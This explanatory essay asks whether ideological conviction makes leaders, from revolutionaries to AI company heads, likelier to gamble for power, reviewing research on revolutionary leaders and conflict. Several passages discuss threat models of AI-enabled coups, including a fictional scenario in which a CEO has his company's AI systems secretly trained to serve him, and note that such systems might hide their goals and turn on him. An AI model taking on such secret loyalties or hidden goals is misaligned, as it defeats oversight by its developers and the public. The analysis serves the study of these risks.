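# Ideological conviction and risk-taking among leaders, from revolutionaries to the heads of AI companies

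## What is being asked, and what it takes to answer

Ideological conviction is a firm belief that a cause is right and important enough to justify large sacrifices by oneself or others. Political scientists have looked for its effects mostly among revolutionaries, who risked their lives for a cause and then commanded armies. Such leaders start more international conflicts than others, and Colgan and Weeks (2015), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, cite earlier research finding that revolutions tend to bring particularly aggressive people to power. A newer debate extends this concern to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some of whose founders distrusted the ordinary profit motive from the start.

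The central disagreement in that debate is whether wealth would deter the head of an AI company from seizing power, supposing that whoever directs the strongest AI systems could one day use them to take over a government. Some people think it improbable that such a person would try, because a billionaire has almost nothing left to gain from a coup and a great deal to lose. Others answer that this reasoning covers only people who want money. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, makes this point in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He says there are "very many people who want more power", and many of them will have a lot of control over AI by default.

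The first side relies on the diminishing marginal utility of wealth, the economic idea that each further dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. On his formula every doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 is worth as much to a person as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. A founder who falls from $10 billion to $50,000 loses more than seventeen doublings. To gain as much satisfaction as he stood to lose, he would have to end up with $2 quadrillion, several times all the private wealth in the world. By this reasoning, a founder who is after money should not take such a risk.

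It is less clear how well the formula describes actual billionaires. A commenter under *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says billionaires give away about 6% of their wealth, which is less than one would expect if further money meant nothing to them. The commenter gives no source, so the figure is weak evidence. A founder might also keep a fortune he cannot spend because shares carry votes and he may like running the company. Money can also turn into control on a larger scale. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes two ways in which a small group with a huge AI workforce could become dominant. It could seize power over existing institutions, or it could grow so rich that those institutions no longer mattered. Someone who pursued wealth without limit might therefore gain control without having wanted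 it for its own sake.

Bernoulli's formula also doesn't cover a leader who cares mainly about something other than his own comfort. A person who wants to end disease, or to make sure that a dangerous technology turns out well for everyone, does not tire of that aim as he might tire of luxuries. That seems to make him more likely to gamble. But a failed grab for power could ruin his cause as well as him. It is therefore an open question whether belief in a world-historical mission makes a leader more or less likely to gamble for control than a wish for profit does.

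### Mission, profit, conviction and control

A mission-driven leader mainly wants to change something in the world, regardless of how much money that makes. An example is a doctor who founds a firm to make a cheap malaria drug and turns down a buyer who would raise the price. She may still get rich. A profit-seeking leader mainly wants wealth, for himself or for shareholders, like the owner of a chain of car washes who would sell it for the right price and buy laundries instead. Neither label implies good or bad character, since many missions are bad and a profit-seeker can run an excellent business.

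Conviction is how much a person would give up, or ask others to give up, for a goal. A union organiser has it if she keeps her members on strike through a winter without pay while her savings and theirs run down. A doctor who runs a firm to end malaria may lack it, because she could sincerely want to end the disease and still close the firm after two bad years. This matters for AI companies because a mission statement is easy to write, but the readiness to sacrifice for it is much harder to observe.

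A gamble for control is a risky attempt to gain power that others could no longer check, with a real chance of ruin if it fails. For example, a colonel who attempts a coup will govern the country if the other garrisons follow him and face a court martial if they don't. A founder who forces his partners out of a company also takes a risk and gains power, but this is not a gamble for control because courts, shareholders and regulators can still stop him afterwards. A reckless investment is not one either, because it can ruin the investor without offering anyone unchecked power.

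Most real leaders have mixed motives, as does the chief executive in the best-known fictional case in this debate, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In this scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, he founded his company to cure cancer, fix the climate and perhaps abolish death, but he also likes being in control. When the government threatens to push him aside, both motives lead him to the same choice, and he has the company's AI systems secretly trained to serve him. By the end nobody can tell whether his grand purpose was sincere or a cover for his desire for control. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, founders of actual AI companies adopted some of the most ambitious "prosocial" forms of corporate governance, meaning legal structures that commit a company to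 aims beyond its shareholders' returns. These structures are evidence of what the founders were willing to promise, but the same people also have to raise enormous sums from investors. Most of them therefore can't be classed as driven only by mission or only by self-interest, and it makes more sense to ask how the risk changes as the mission carries more weight with a leader.

### Three meanings of "taking more risk"

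Three people cross a frozen lake on a day when the ice breaks under one walker in ten. A daredevil knows this and crosses to save twenty minutes. An optimist crosses because she believes the ice breaks under one walker in a thousand. A father knows the true risk and hates it, but crosses because his child is ill on the far shore. Someone who only counted crossings would classify all three as risk-takers.

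The daredevil has risk tolerance, a willingness to accept a chance of heavy loss for a chance of gain. The optimist misjudges the odds and would walk round if she knew them. The father cares more about getting to the other side, and would be as careful as anyone if nobody were waiting for him there.

Conviction could work in each of these ways. A leader who thinks history is on his side may overrate his chances. A cautious person may accept a danger that frightens him because the cause seems worth it. Conviction may also have no effect, and the road to power may favour people who enjoy danger, whatever they believe. Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, explains certain leaders' "risky gambles" in terms of identity and emotion. That explanation fits all of the walkers, since strong feeling can make people indifferent to a danger, blind to it, or willing to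 bear it for their own side.

Better information would stop the optimist but not the father, who needs a bridge. The fictional chief executive shows how this might apply to AI. He cannot inspect the goals of the systems he has corrupted, so he cannot tell from the outside whether they serve him or are using him and will later turn on him. The AI Futures Project remarks that he may need to be unreasonably confident in their loyalty to go ahead, and suggests that the doubt might deter people in his position. It would not deter an optimist, but it would deter a father who saw the danger clearly and believed that a disloyal machine would destroy what he was trying to save.

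### Why the head of an AI company might have the means

Davidson said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI systems may soon surpass the best humans at designing weapons, controlling military systems, persuasion, political strategy and hacking, and that a single company may own the strongest ones. If those systems also do the company's research, its leader could direct them without the many employees, officials and soldiers whose cooperation every ruler has needed until now.

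People inside the industry take the possibility seriously. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists in order of severity the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he calls "the next tier of risk". These companies control data centres, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But he says they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of the steps needed to seize power would be illegal for a company or at least highly suspicious. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power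 had gathered in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems do not take over first. Anyone making such a guess has to judge both whether a chief executive could succeed and whether he would try. The group's scenario concentrates on how he could succeed. It assumes a power-hungry chief executive who acts when the opportunity comes, and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is.

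### Odds and probability

Statistical studies of leaders often report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In a pack of 52 cards, 13 are spades, so the probability of drawing a spade is 25% and the odds are 25% over 75%, or 1 to 3. Half the cards are red, so the probability of drawing a red card is 50% and the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. The odds ratio for a red card compared with a spade is 1 divided by one third, which is 3, although a red card is only twice as likely as a spade.

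Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski, in *Odds Ratios* (2018), a guide for readers of the medical journal *JAMA*, warn that people often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. The two are nearly equal when an event is rare, but the odds ratio overstates the relative difference when the event is common, increasingly so once it happens to more than about one in ten of the comparison group. An odds ratio of 2 can mean 1% against 0.5%, or 50% against 33%. Someone told only that one kind of leader has twice the odds of starting a conflict cannot tell whether the gap is half a percentage point or seventeen.

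The guide also cautions against directly comparing odds ratios from different studies. Researchers normally adjust for other factors, such as a country's wealth or a leader's age, and adding a factor to the statistical model changes the odds ratio even when that factor is unrelated to the one under study. A ratio of 3 in one article and 2 in another therefore does not show that the first effect is bigger.

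### An answer pieced together from other cases

No head of an AI company has attempted to seize power, and Davidson told AXRP that private firms of any kind have rarely staged coups. Those that did, he said, were usually rich American companies operating in very poor countries. His example is the "banana republic", where a fruit company arranged a military coup that suited its interests. This was hardly a gamble for control in the sense used here, since the company was seeking profit through friendly terms and left the governing to others. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to take over a country with its own weapons. Arms makers need soldiers to use what they sell, and their competitors would have to join the plot; he thinks advanced AI could remove both obstacles. He also could not think of a successful coup by mercenaries. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, brought up Yevgeny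 Prigozhin, whose private army started towards Moscow in 2023 and then turned back.

Military officers have a much longer record. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. Most took place outside the mature democracies where the leading Western AI companies are based. A colonel's motives are often as unclear as a chief executive's, though, and we can't tell from a list of coups which leaders acted from conviction and which wanted money.

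Revolutionary leaders are more useful because most of them plausibly believed in something. The first step is to establish how often they started conflicts, although this is an imperfect stand-in for the risks people take to seize power, since a ruler who attacks a neighbour already holds it. The next is to work out how much of that record is due to the leaders themselves. *Revolutionary Pathways* (Colgan and Lucas, 2017) separates the effect of the new leader's administration from the upheaval of the revolution, which unsettles relations with other states whoever is in charge. Leaders may also fight more simply because nobody can restrain them. Whatever these factors don't explain has to be attributed to particular beliefs, because some doctrines call for action now and others teach patience.

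The next step is to calculate how likely success would have to look before a given person preferred the gamble to leaving things as they are. Business founders are a closer comparison for AI leaders than revolutionaries are, because they run companies and often profess a mission, though few of them ever face a choice as extreme as a coup. After that, the evidence has to come from the AI companies. Their leaders' statements are some evidence, but choices that required sacrifice are stronger, and it matters a good deal whether belief in a mission has so far made these companies slow down or race. Finally, even a fully convinced leader may depend on employees, investors and a board, some of whom can refuse to go along.

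## How often revolutionary leaders start conflicts

Counting the conflicts that revolutionary leaders start requires a list of such leaders, and for a long time political scientists had no agreed list. Stephen Walt's book *Revolution and War* used ten clear cases, while another scholar counted 24 revolutions during the Cold War alone. Researchers who choose their own cases can easily favor revolutions that led to wars, so the political scientist Jeff Colgan wrote rules that coders could apply to every government in the world, peaceful or not. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) used the resulting list to study why oil-exporting countries get into so many conflicts.

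### Who counts as a revolutionary leader

Colgan's rules set two conditions, and the first is that the leader came to power irregularly. Either he led an armed attack on his own state at some point in his rise, or mass demonstrations or an uprising helped decide the change of government. An attack that failed years earlier also counts. Hitler meets this condition because he led a failed coup in the 1920s, although he took office a decade later without one. Lenin and Stalin meet it as senior leaders of the Russian Revolution. Khrushchev does not, because he was only a young soldier in the Red Army.

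Once in power, the leader must also have transformed his country. Colgan looked for dramatic change in at least three of seven areas:

- how the country chooses its chief executive, and how much power he has
- who owns property
- the relationship between state and religion
- the official political ideology
- the official name of the state
- the legal standing of ethnic groups and of women
- whether a revolutionary council or committee governs

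The coders compared each government with the one before it, not with an outside standard, so a change from theocracy to monarchy counts as much as the reverse.

Iran in 1979 meets both conditions. Mass demonstrations helped bring down the shah, so Ayatollah Khomeini came to power by an irregular route. His government then replaced the monarchy with a clerical Supreme Leader, gave the clergy political dominance, segregated the sexes and wrote unequal inheritance into law, and renamed the country the Islamic Republic of Iran. These changes cover four areas, one more than the rules require. This result is unsurprising, since Colgan chose the seven areas by studying five famous revolutions, those in China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua.

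Colgan's list leaves out two kinds of government, even if they changed a great deal. He excluded leaders whom foreign powers had installed after a major war, because such leaders often cannot run their own foreign policy. He also excluded the first government of a new state, because there is often no earlier government to compare it with. The second exclusion is a drawback for studying conviction, since it can remove people who spent years fighting for their country's independence.

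### How often they start disputes

The list covers 1,076 governments in 170 countries from 1945 to 2001, counting each leader's unbroken time in office as one government. At least two people coded each case independently. They classed 84 governments, about 8%, as revolutionary.

For each country and year, Colgan then counted the new militarized interstate disputes in which that country was the aggressor. These disputes range from threats to full-scale wars. He defined the aggressor as the state that wanted to change the existing situation by force, even if the other side fired first. Because he counted only the start of a dispute, the method misses some large gambles. Khomeini did not start the war with Iraq, which invaded Iran in 1980. But the count leaves out his decision to fight on after Iraq offered to settle in 1982, which prolonged the war by six years and brought huge losses to his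 country.

Colgan's statistical model estimates how many disputes a country starts in a year, after allowing for its population, income, borders, region, degree of democracy, time at peace and several other factors. The table gives the results for a country that is average in population, income, borders, democracy and religion. An oil state is one whose net oil exports bring in at least 10% of national income. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each estimate is.

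| Disputes started per year | Other leaders | Revolutionary leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Not an oil state | 0.11 (0.09 to 0.13) | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.21) |
| Oil state | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) | 0.39 (0.22 to 0.67) |

Outside the oil states, an ordinary leader starts a dispute about once every nine years and a revolutionary leader about once every six. Colgan puts the difference at 46%. Colgan also found a difference when comparing each country only with itself at other times, which is a useful check because some countries have dangerous neighbours whoever governs them.

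Oil makes the gap much larger. A revolutionary leader of an oil state starts 0.39 disputes a year, more than three times the rate of an ordinary leader without oil. Oil alone has no such effect, and ordinary leaders of oil states may even be slightly more peaceful than others. Colgan argues that oil money goes straight to the state, so a leader can use it to buy weapons and to buy off people who might punish him if a conflict goes badly. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after eight years of fruitless war with Iran, and again after he lost Kuwait. The interval around 0.39 is wide because only 125 country-years combine oil with a revolutionary leader. Colgan repeated the analysis leaving out Iraq, Iran and the other important cases one at a time, and the result did not change materially.

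The effect grew stronger when he narrowed the definition of a revolutionary leader to eleven unmistakable cases, among them Mao, Castro, Khomeini, Pol Pot and Qaddafi. Leaders who had come to power by force but had not transformed their countries behaved differently from the revolutionaries, so taking power by force does not by itself explain the revolutionaries' record of conflict.

Colgan discusses Russia under Boris Yeltsin as an exception. After its revolution in 1990–91, Russia was not markedly more aggressive than the Soviet Union had been. Colgan points out that this revolution spread power out instead of concentrating it. He adds that the Soviet regime had been the West's main antagonist, so people who rejected it had reason to avoid disputes abroad. Both points are plausible, though he made them after seeing the result. They suggest that a revolution's aims affect how aggressive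 the state becomes.

### Why revolutions might favour people who take risks

Colgan argues that nobody becomes a successful revolutionary leader without considerable risk tolerance, and that leaders keep this trait in office. On the way to power they also get used to settling political disputes by force and learn to mobilise a population for mass violence. He claims that revolutions select for certain characteristics more often than elections or successions do, but not that all revolutionaries share one personality. He also argues that revolutions remove the institutions that might have restrained the leader.

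In *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013), Colgan extended the argument from governments to individual people. He defined revolutionary leaders as individuals who "personally helped transform" the existing social, political and economic relationships in their state. According to Kim's *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016), Colgan's article found that governments led by such people were more likely than others to use military force for foreign policy aims. Kim also cites its argument that very risk-averse people are unlikely to start a revolution and win it.

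The argument relies on a selection effect, and an invented example shows how strong such an effect can be. Suppose a country has 1,000 dissidents, of whom 100 are daring and 900 are cautious. If half of the daring ones and 2% of the cautious ones take up arms, there will be 50 daring rebels and 18 cautious ones. If both groups are equally likely to win and power changes nobody, nearly three quarters of the winners will be daring, compared with a tenth of all the dissidents.

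The arithmetic would be the same if the 100 were people of deep conviction and the 900 were lukewarm. Conviction could bring people into a revolution just as daring could. Colgan's winners might have had either trait, and it would be hard to tell which afterwards.

### Former rebels and soldiers

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, collected data on what more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 had done before they took office. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in a national army without seeing combat.

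A 2012 working paper by Horowitz and Stam estimated the chance that a leader starts a dispute in a given year, though the published version may have revised the figures. The chance was 11% for leaders who had never been rebels and 17% for those who had. It was 12% for leaders without military service, 13% for combat veterans and 18% for those who had served without fighting. For former rebels who had also served without fighting, it was 24%. In relative terms, a rebel past raised the chance by 58% and service without combat raised it by 55%.

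"Rebel" is a much wider category than "revolutionary leader". In most decades, between 20% and 30% of the world's leaders had been rebels, including the leaders of newly independent colonies and Europeans who had joined the resistance in the Second World War, such as Charles de Gaulle. Horowitz and Stam also checked whether former rebels start more disputes only because they take office in turbulent times. The result held when they controlled for recent civil war, irregular entry into office and Colgan's coding of revolutionary leaders, so a rebel past predicts disputes even among leaders who never remade their countries.

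This seems to conflict with Colgan's finding that coming to power by force is not enough. Both findings can be true if the struggle itself is what matters. Kim notes that most coup leaders are officers or other insiders, and that coups tend to be short and often bloodless. Rebels may spend years in danger of prison or death. Classifying leaders only by how they took office puts coup leaders and rebels in the same group.

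Former rebels clearly threaten and skirmish more than other leaders, but the evidence that they start more wars is weaker. In the main model, a rebel past had no statistically significant effect on the chance of starting a war, although the effect became significant when Horowitz and Stam left out their measures of earlier victories and defeats.

Many scholars think that successful rebels come to believe in force because it worked for them. The evidence on wars fits this theory, but the evidence on disputes gives it little support. In the raw figures, leaders who had lost a rebellion started disputes in 36% of observations, compared with 24% for those who had won one. Horowitz and Stam warn that a few aggressive leaders such as Mao can distort the figures for small groups like these. After they controlled for other factors, neither winning nor losing a rebellion made a clear difference to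 disputes. However, leaders who had won a rebellion were over 50% more likely than others to start a war.

Outside strongly autocratic and military regimes, combat veterans were, surprisingly, no more likely than other leaders to start disputes. Horowitz and Stam think direct experience of danger makes most people more careful, whereas service without combat makes people comfortable with armies without teaching them the harm war does. Rebels also face danger, but those who lead rebel groups have usually chosen it. If this is right, living through danger does not make someone a risk-taker, and the rebels' later record has more to do with the kind of person who volunteers.

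### Scoring leaders from their biographies

In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Horowitz, Stam and their colleague Cali Ellis then combined many of a leader's experiences into a risk index, which runs from 0 for the most risk-averse leader to 100 for the most risk-accepting. Stam told Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight* that the team had recorded about 50 facts about the early life of each of 2,500 leaders, including whether he was an orphan, what his parents did for a living, and whether he had served in an army or suffered trauma. They chose experiences that psychologists link to "disinhibition", which Stam illustrated with a driver who sees an empty, straight road with no police and decides to find out how fast his car will go.

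Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), in the chapter *The Experiences That Matter I*, say that leaders such as Mao and Qaddafi were more disinhibited partly because of how they came to power and partly because of their personal beliefs about how well violence works. Such a belief concerns whether violence works, not whether it is right, so a mercenary with no cause may hold it as firmly as a revolutionary does.

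Stam was surprised to find that most leaders are risk-averse. Some of the exceptions also surprised him. Ronald Reagan is among the ten most risk-accepting leaders since 1870, and John F. Kennedy also scores high, yet neither fought a major war. José Figueres of Costa Rica, who abolished his country's army, has a fairly high score too. Stam said that Reagan's riskiest choice was probably offering nuclear disarmament to Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan thought it immoral to keep the peace by threatening annihilation, so he made the offer, although national security experts would have called it far too dangerous.

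If Stam is right, Reagan is a good example of a leader whose conviction led him to gamble for peace. But cases like his also make the index harder to test. It was built to predict the use of force against other countries, yet Stam also counts it as a risk when a high scorer disarms. On those terms, almost any bold decision could confirm a high score, and a leader who did nothing could be said to have risked being attacked.

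In 2020, Carter and Smith took a different approach. They treated willingness to use force as a hidden trait and inferred it from each leader's psychological characteristics, political orientation and background, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from answers to many questions. To fix the direction of the scale, they gave Hitler a starting score of +1 and the Dalai Lama −1, then adjusted every leader's score to fit the data. *Leaders and War*, a chapter in an online introduction to research on conflict, describes the method and some of its results. Georgios Kondylis of Greece had the most hawkish score, nearly +2, and Bill Clinton the most dovish, −0.74. Franklin Roosevelt scored slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler.

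The chapter also repeats the test with a newer list of conflicts, which other researchers published in 2024. With borders and major-power status held at their averages, the most dovish leader had about a 3% chance of starting a conflict in a given year, and the most hawkish had about 6%. The estimate is noisy, and most leaders are much closer together on the scale, so the difference in risk between them is smaller.

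These measures are less independent than they look. Carter and Smith drew on the biographical data that Horowitz, Stam and Ellis collected, so the two scores could share the same mistakes. Horowitz and Stam, and later Kim, took their revolutionary leaders from Colgan's list. Van Orden treats the link between revolutionary leaders and conflict as an "important empirical regularity" that needs explaining, and does not try to establish it again. The data are also old. Colgan's 2010 analysis stops in 2001, and *Leaders and War*, which draws on research presented at a conference in 2026, still uses leader scores that end in 2004.

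### Mass killing at home

Kim asked whether revolutionary leaders are also more dangerous to their own people. The study covers 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and counts 41 cases in which a state began a genocide or a politicide, the mass killing of people for their political position. Revolutionary leaders ruled in 13% of the country-years but were responsible for 18 of the 41 cases, or 44%.

Some of that difference could come from civil war, poverty or instability. After accounting for these, Kim estimated the chance that a mass killing begins in a given year at 1.3% under a revolutionary leader and 0.3% under any other. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a revolutionary leader would have about a 12% chance of beginning a mass killing within ten years, compared with 3% for another leader, though the great majority of revolutionary leaders would never begin one.

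Leaders who seized power without transforming their countries were not significantly more likely than regular leaders to begin a mass killing, which matches what Colgan found for international disputes. Among revolutionary leaders, the risk was highest at the start, then fell, and rose again after about six years in office. Stalin's collectivisation and Mao's Cultural Revolution both came long after their revolutions. Kim suggests that such leaders are sometimes disappointed by the society they have made and try to revive the original radicalism.

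Kim also came closer than the other researchers to measuring belief. About half of the revolutionary leaders on the list had an exclusionary ideology, meaning a doctrine whose overriding purpose justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Examples include strict forms of Marxism-Leninism and some doctrines of ethnic superiority. Only these revolutionaries were significantly more likely than regular leaders to begin mass killings, and the difference between them and the other revolutionaries is also statistically significant (p = 0.026).

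This is good evidence that the content of a belief matters. It is weaker evidence of how strongly anyone held that belief, because the measure records the doctrine that a ruling group promoted. Kim adds that the results cannot show how much is due to ideological ambition and how much to past violence or attitudes towards risk. They also cannot separate the effect of a leader's character from that of the loyal, disciplined organisations that long struggles often produce, which he would need to carry out a mass killing.

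### Reading "revolutionary" as "convinced"

Colgan's coders recorded what leaders did to their countries' institutions. Official ideology is only one of the seven areas they coded, and a leader can qualify as revolutionary without changing it. A revolutionary leader in these findings is therefore not simply a leader with strong beliefs.

A colonel who seizes power with tanks, replaces the elected presidency with rule by decree, renames the country and governs through a Revolutionary Council would count as a revolutionary leader because he has changed three areas, although he may not believe in any cause. A bishop who leads huge demonstrations against a regime that tortures its prisoners, and who would die for her cause, might become president when the regime falls. If she closed the torture chambers, left the constitution, property and religion as they were, and then retired, she would not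 count as a revolutionary leader, although her conviction was far stronger than the colonel's.

Even a change of official ideology is weak evidence of belief. A ruler may announce that his country is now socialist because he wants Soviet weapons, while a sincere socialist who already governs a socialist country has no need to change its official ideology.

Colgan's 46% figure comes from comparing leaders who overturned their countries' institutions with leaders who did not. Conviction might explain all of that difference, some of it or none. Many people with strong convictions never appear in the data. Some were shot or imprisoned after leading failed revolutions. Others believed in a cause just as firmly but thought a revolution would put it at too much risk, and became teachers, trade unionists or members of parliament. To learn how often conviction leads people to take risks, one would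 have to count them too.

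## Telling the leader's character apart from circumstances and weak checks

A revolution changes more than the leader. It alarms neighbouring governments, leaves the new rulers with enemies at home, and often removes the parliament, party or officer corps that could have restrained them. Any of these changes might lead to more conflict, even under a timid leader without strong convictions. Colgan's 46% gap between revolutionary and other leaders is therefore weak evidence about anyone's character or convictions until we know how much of the gap these changes would have caused under any leader.

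### What else might cause the conflicts

In *Revolution and War*, Stephen Walt argues that revolutions lead to war mainly by changing how much of a threat states see in each other. Nobody knows how strong the new regime is or what it wants. Its neighbours fear that the revolution will spread, while the regime fears that they will arm its exiled opponents. Each side may also think the other would be easy to beat. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Saddam Hussein feared that Khomeini would stir up Iraq's Shia majority, and he thought that purges had weakened Iran's army. Such fears and misjudgments could lead even two cautious governments into war.

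Colgan's rule for identifying the aggressor removes part of this effect, since Iraq's invasion does not count against Iran. But he would still count a regime as the aggressor if it seized a border province because it wrongly expected to be invaded through that province.

Zeev Maoz, in *Domestic Sources of Global Change*, puts more weight on the pressure on a new regime from inside and outside the country. Its opponents at home may still be fighting, and a foreign quarrel might help unite the population. Other governments may refuse to recognise it or help its enemies. If Maoz is right, a different leader in the same position might well have done the same.

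Theda Skocpol wrote that revolutionaries who win have usually learned to organise huge numbers of ordinary people, and that they can use the same skill to raise armies. Revolutionary France did this in 1793, when it conscripted unmarried men between 18 and 25. A leader with such an army may accept a fight that a weaker ruler would decline, even if he is no more inclined to take risks.

Ted Gurr's explanation does concern the leader himself. He argues that people who have won and kept power by violence get into the habit of using it. This fits Horowitz and Stam's finding that former rebels who had lost their rebellions started disputes at least as often as those who had won, since a habit doesn't depend on success. But the habit doesn't require ideological conviction either. A smuggler who joined a rebellion for the loot and fought for ten years could acquire the same habit as the idealist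 beside him.

These explanations differ in when they predict that conflict should die down.

| Explanation | When conflict should fall |
|---|---|
| Fear and uncertainty between states | After a few years, as governments learn what to expect of each other |
| Pressure from inside and outside | Once the regime has beaten its opponents and other states accept it |
| Skill at mobilising people | When the organisations that did the mobilising decay |
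| The leader's habits, character or beliefs | When the leader goes |
| Weak checks on the leader | When some body becomes able to restrain or remove him |

Several of these things often happen at once. Stalin was a revolutionary leader in Colgan's data and ruled without restraint. His successor Khrushchev had not led the revolution, and his colleagues were strong enough to remove him, which they did in 1964. If the Soviet Union behaved differently after Stalin's death in 1953, it would be hard to say whether that was because its leader was no longer a revolutionary or because the party leadership could now remove him.

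### Separating the upheaval from the leader

Colgan and Lucas tried to separate some of these causes. They argue, much as Walt does, that the upheaval itself has effects. But they also think the new leader has a separate influence for as long as he governs, because he is more willing to challenge the existing order and has publicly committed himself to new policies. An effect that fades soon after the revolution probably comes from the upheaval, while one that lasts throughout the leader's time in office is more likely to come from him.

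Colgan and Lucas compared the effects of the leader and the upheaval on three outcomes. The upheaval itself reduced economic growth for a short time. The leader had a long-term effect on the probability that other states would impose sanctions on his country. Both the upheaval and the leader changed the country's alliances. Colgan and Lucas conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether leaders or events matter more in general, because the answer depends on the outcome.

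They did not run this test on militarized disputes. The closest result, on sanctions, suggests that revolutionary leaders do something that other governments still object to long after the shock has passed. However, foreign governments decide whom to sanction, so the result also reflects their opinion of the leader.

An effect of the leader's administration is also not necessarily an effect of his beliefs. Suppose a general promises crowds that he will recover a lost province. He may not care about the province, but once in power he can't easily abandon the promise, and his neighbours will treat him as a threat for as long as he governs. Colgan and Lucas count such public commitments as part of the leader's influence, along with his own willingness to challenge other states.

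### When nobody can restrain the leader

Colgan and Weeks think the kind of government a revolution leaves behind explains why only some revolutions lead to conflict. After the revolution in Vietnam, the leaders of the Communist Party governed collectively, while in Libya, Muammar Qaddafi concentrated power in his own hands. A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which no party, army or other body can restrain or remove the ruler.

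Revolutions often end this way because they destroy the old institutions before new ones are strong enough to replace them. The leader of the winning side can then fill the army and the ministries with people who owe him their positions. According to Colgan and Weeks, this affects conflict by giving power to leaders who want to change the international order and tolerate high risk, and by keeping them in office.

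They found that revolutions frequently produce personalist regimes, and that revolutions ending in personalist rule are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those ending in other forms of government. Revolution alone can't explain this difference, since all these countries had one, though some revolutions may have alarmed neighbouring countries more than others.

A leader's time in office matters because small yearly differences in risk accumulate. To take invented figures, suppose a revolutionary leader whom others can restrain has a 10% chance of starting a dispute each year and governs for 8 years, while an unrestrained one has a 15% chance and governs for 12 years. On average, the restrained leader would start disputes in 0.8 years of his rule and the unrestrained one in 1.8. The higher yearly chance and the longer rule contribute equally to this difference,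 since each alone would raise the average by half. The chance of starting at least one dispute would be about 57% for the restrained leader and 86% for the unrestrained one.

The calculation assumes that the chance stays the same every year and that fighting does not affect how long a leader survives, but a lost war might well end his rule.

Weak checks may not account for all the extra conflict under personalist revolutionaries. Most personalist rulers had to defeat the colleagues who could have restrained them, so they are not a random sample of revolutionaries. Some of the extra conflict may therefore reflect another selection effect, a pattern that arises because only certain kinds of people reach power by a given route, not because office or belief changed them.

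The invented dissidents of the previous section illustrate this. Their rebellion produced 50 daring winners and 18 cautious ones. Suppose each winner could purge his rivals, at the risk of being shot if the purge failed. If half of the daring winners and a sixth of the cautious ones succeeded, 25 daring and 3 cautious winners would become personalist rulers. Nearly 90% of these unrestrained rulers would be daring, compared with about 63% of those who still answered to a party. The unrestrained rulers would then start more conflicts even if restraints had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

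### Unchecked rulers who led no revolution

It would help to know how personalist rulers who have not led a revolution behave, because they are the nearest political match to leaders who want power for themselves. Ferdinand Marcos, for example, was elected president of the Philippines in 1965. He declared martial law in 1972, a year before the constitution would have ended his time in office, and amassed an enormous fortune. If rulers like him started as many conflicts as unchecked revolutionaries, there would be little reason to blame a revolutionary past for the revolutionaries' conflicts, let alone conviction.

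Weeks compared dictatorships in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and found that personalist ones were more prone to start conflicts, while civilian regimes whose leading figures could hold the ruler to account were no more belligerent than democracies. But her personalist rulers included revolutionaries, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether personalist rulers who weren't revolutionaries were also more prone to start conflicts.

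The main finding of Colgan and Weeks doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from comparing revolutions with each other. Removing the checks may matter only when the ruler already wants to fight, just as the absence of police lets Stam's driver speed on the empty road but wouldn't affect a driver who dislikes speed. In that case an unchecked ruler like Marcos would start not many more conflicts than an ordinary leader. Or perhaps almost anyone becomes aggressive once nobody can stop him, and Marcos would be about as dangerous to his neighbours as an unchecked revolutionary. Weeks's result is compatible with both ideas, since it could be due entirely to the revolutionaries among her personalist rulers.

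If unchecked revolutionaries start more conflicts than unchecked non-revolutionary rulers like Marcos, the difference would reflect what a revolution adds when checks are already weak. That would include the effects of the neighbours' fear, the regime's mobilised population and the leader's habit of violence, as well as any effect of his beliefs.

Calling rulers like Marcos self-interested is also a simplification. Some unchecked rulers who never led a revolution are nationalists or religious believers, and some revolutionaries enrich their families. Comparing the two groups would therefore show how rulers act when they haven't led a revolution, and only indirectly how they act when they have no cause.

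### Fear of losing office

Personalist rulers also have less reason than most leaders to fear losing their jobs. Many scholars thought this should make them less likely to start conflicts, because a leader in trouble at home might provoke a foreign crisis to distract people or rally them behind him. He might also fight because he expects to lose office anyway, so even a small chance that winning would save him is worth the risk. This idea is known as gambling for resurrection.

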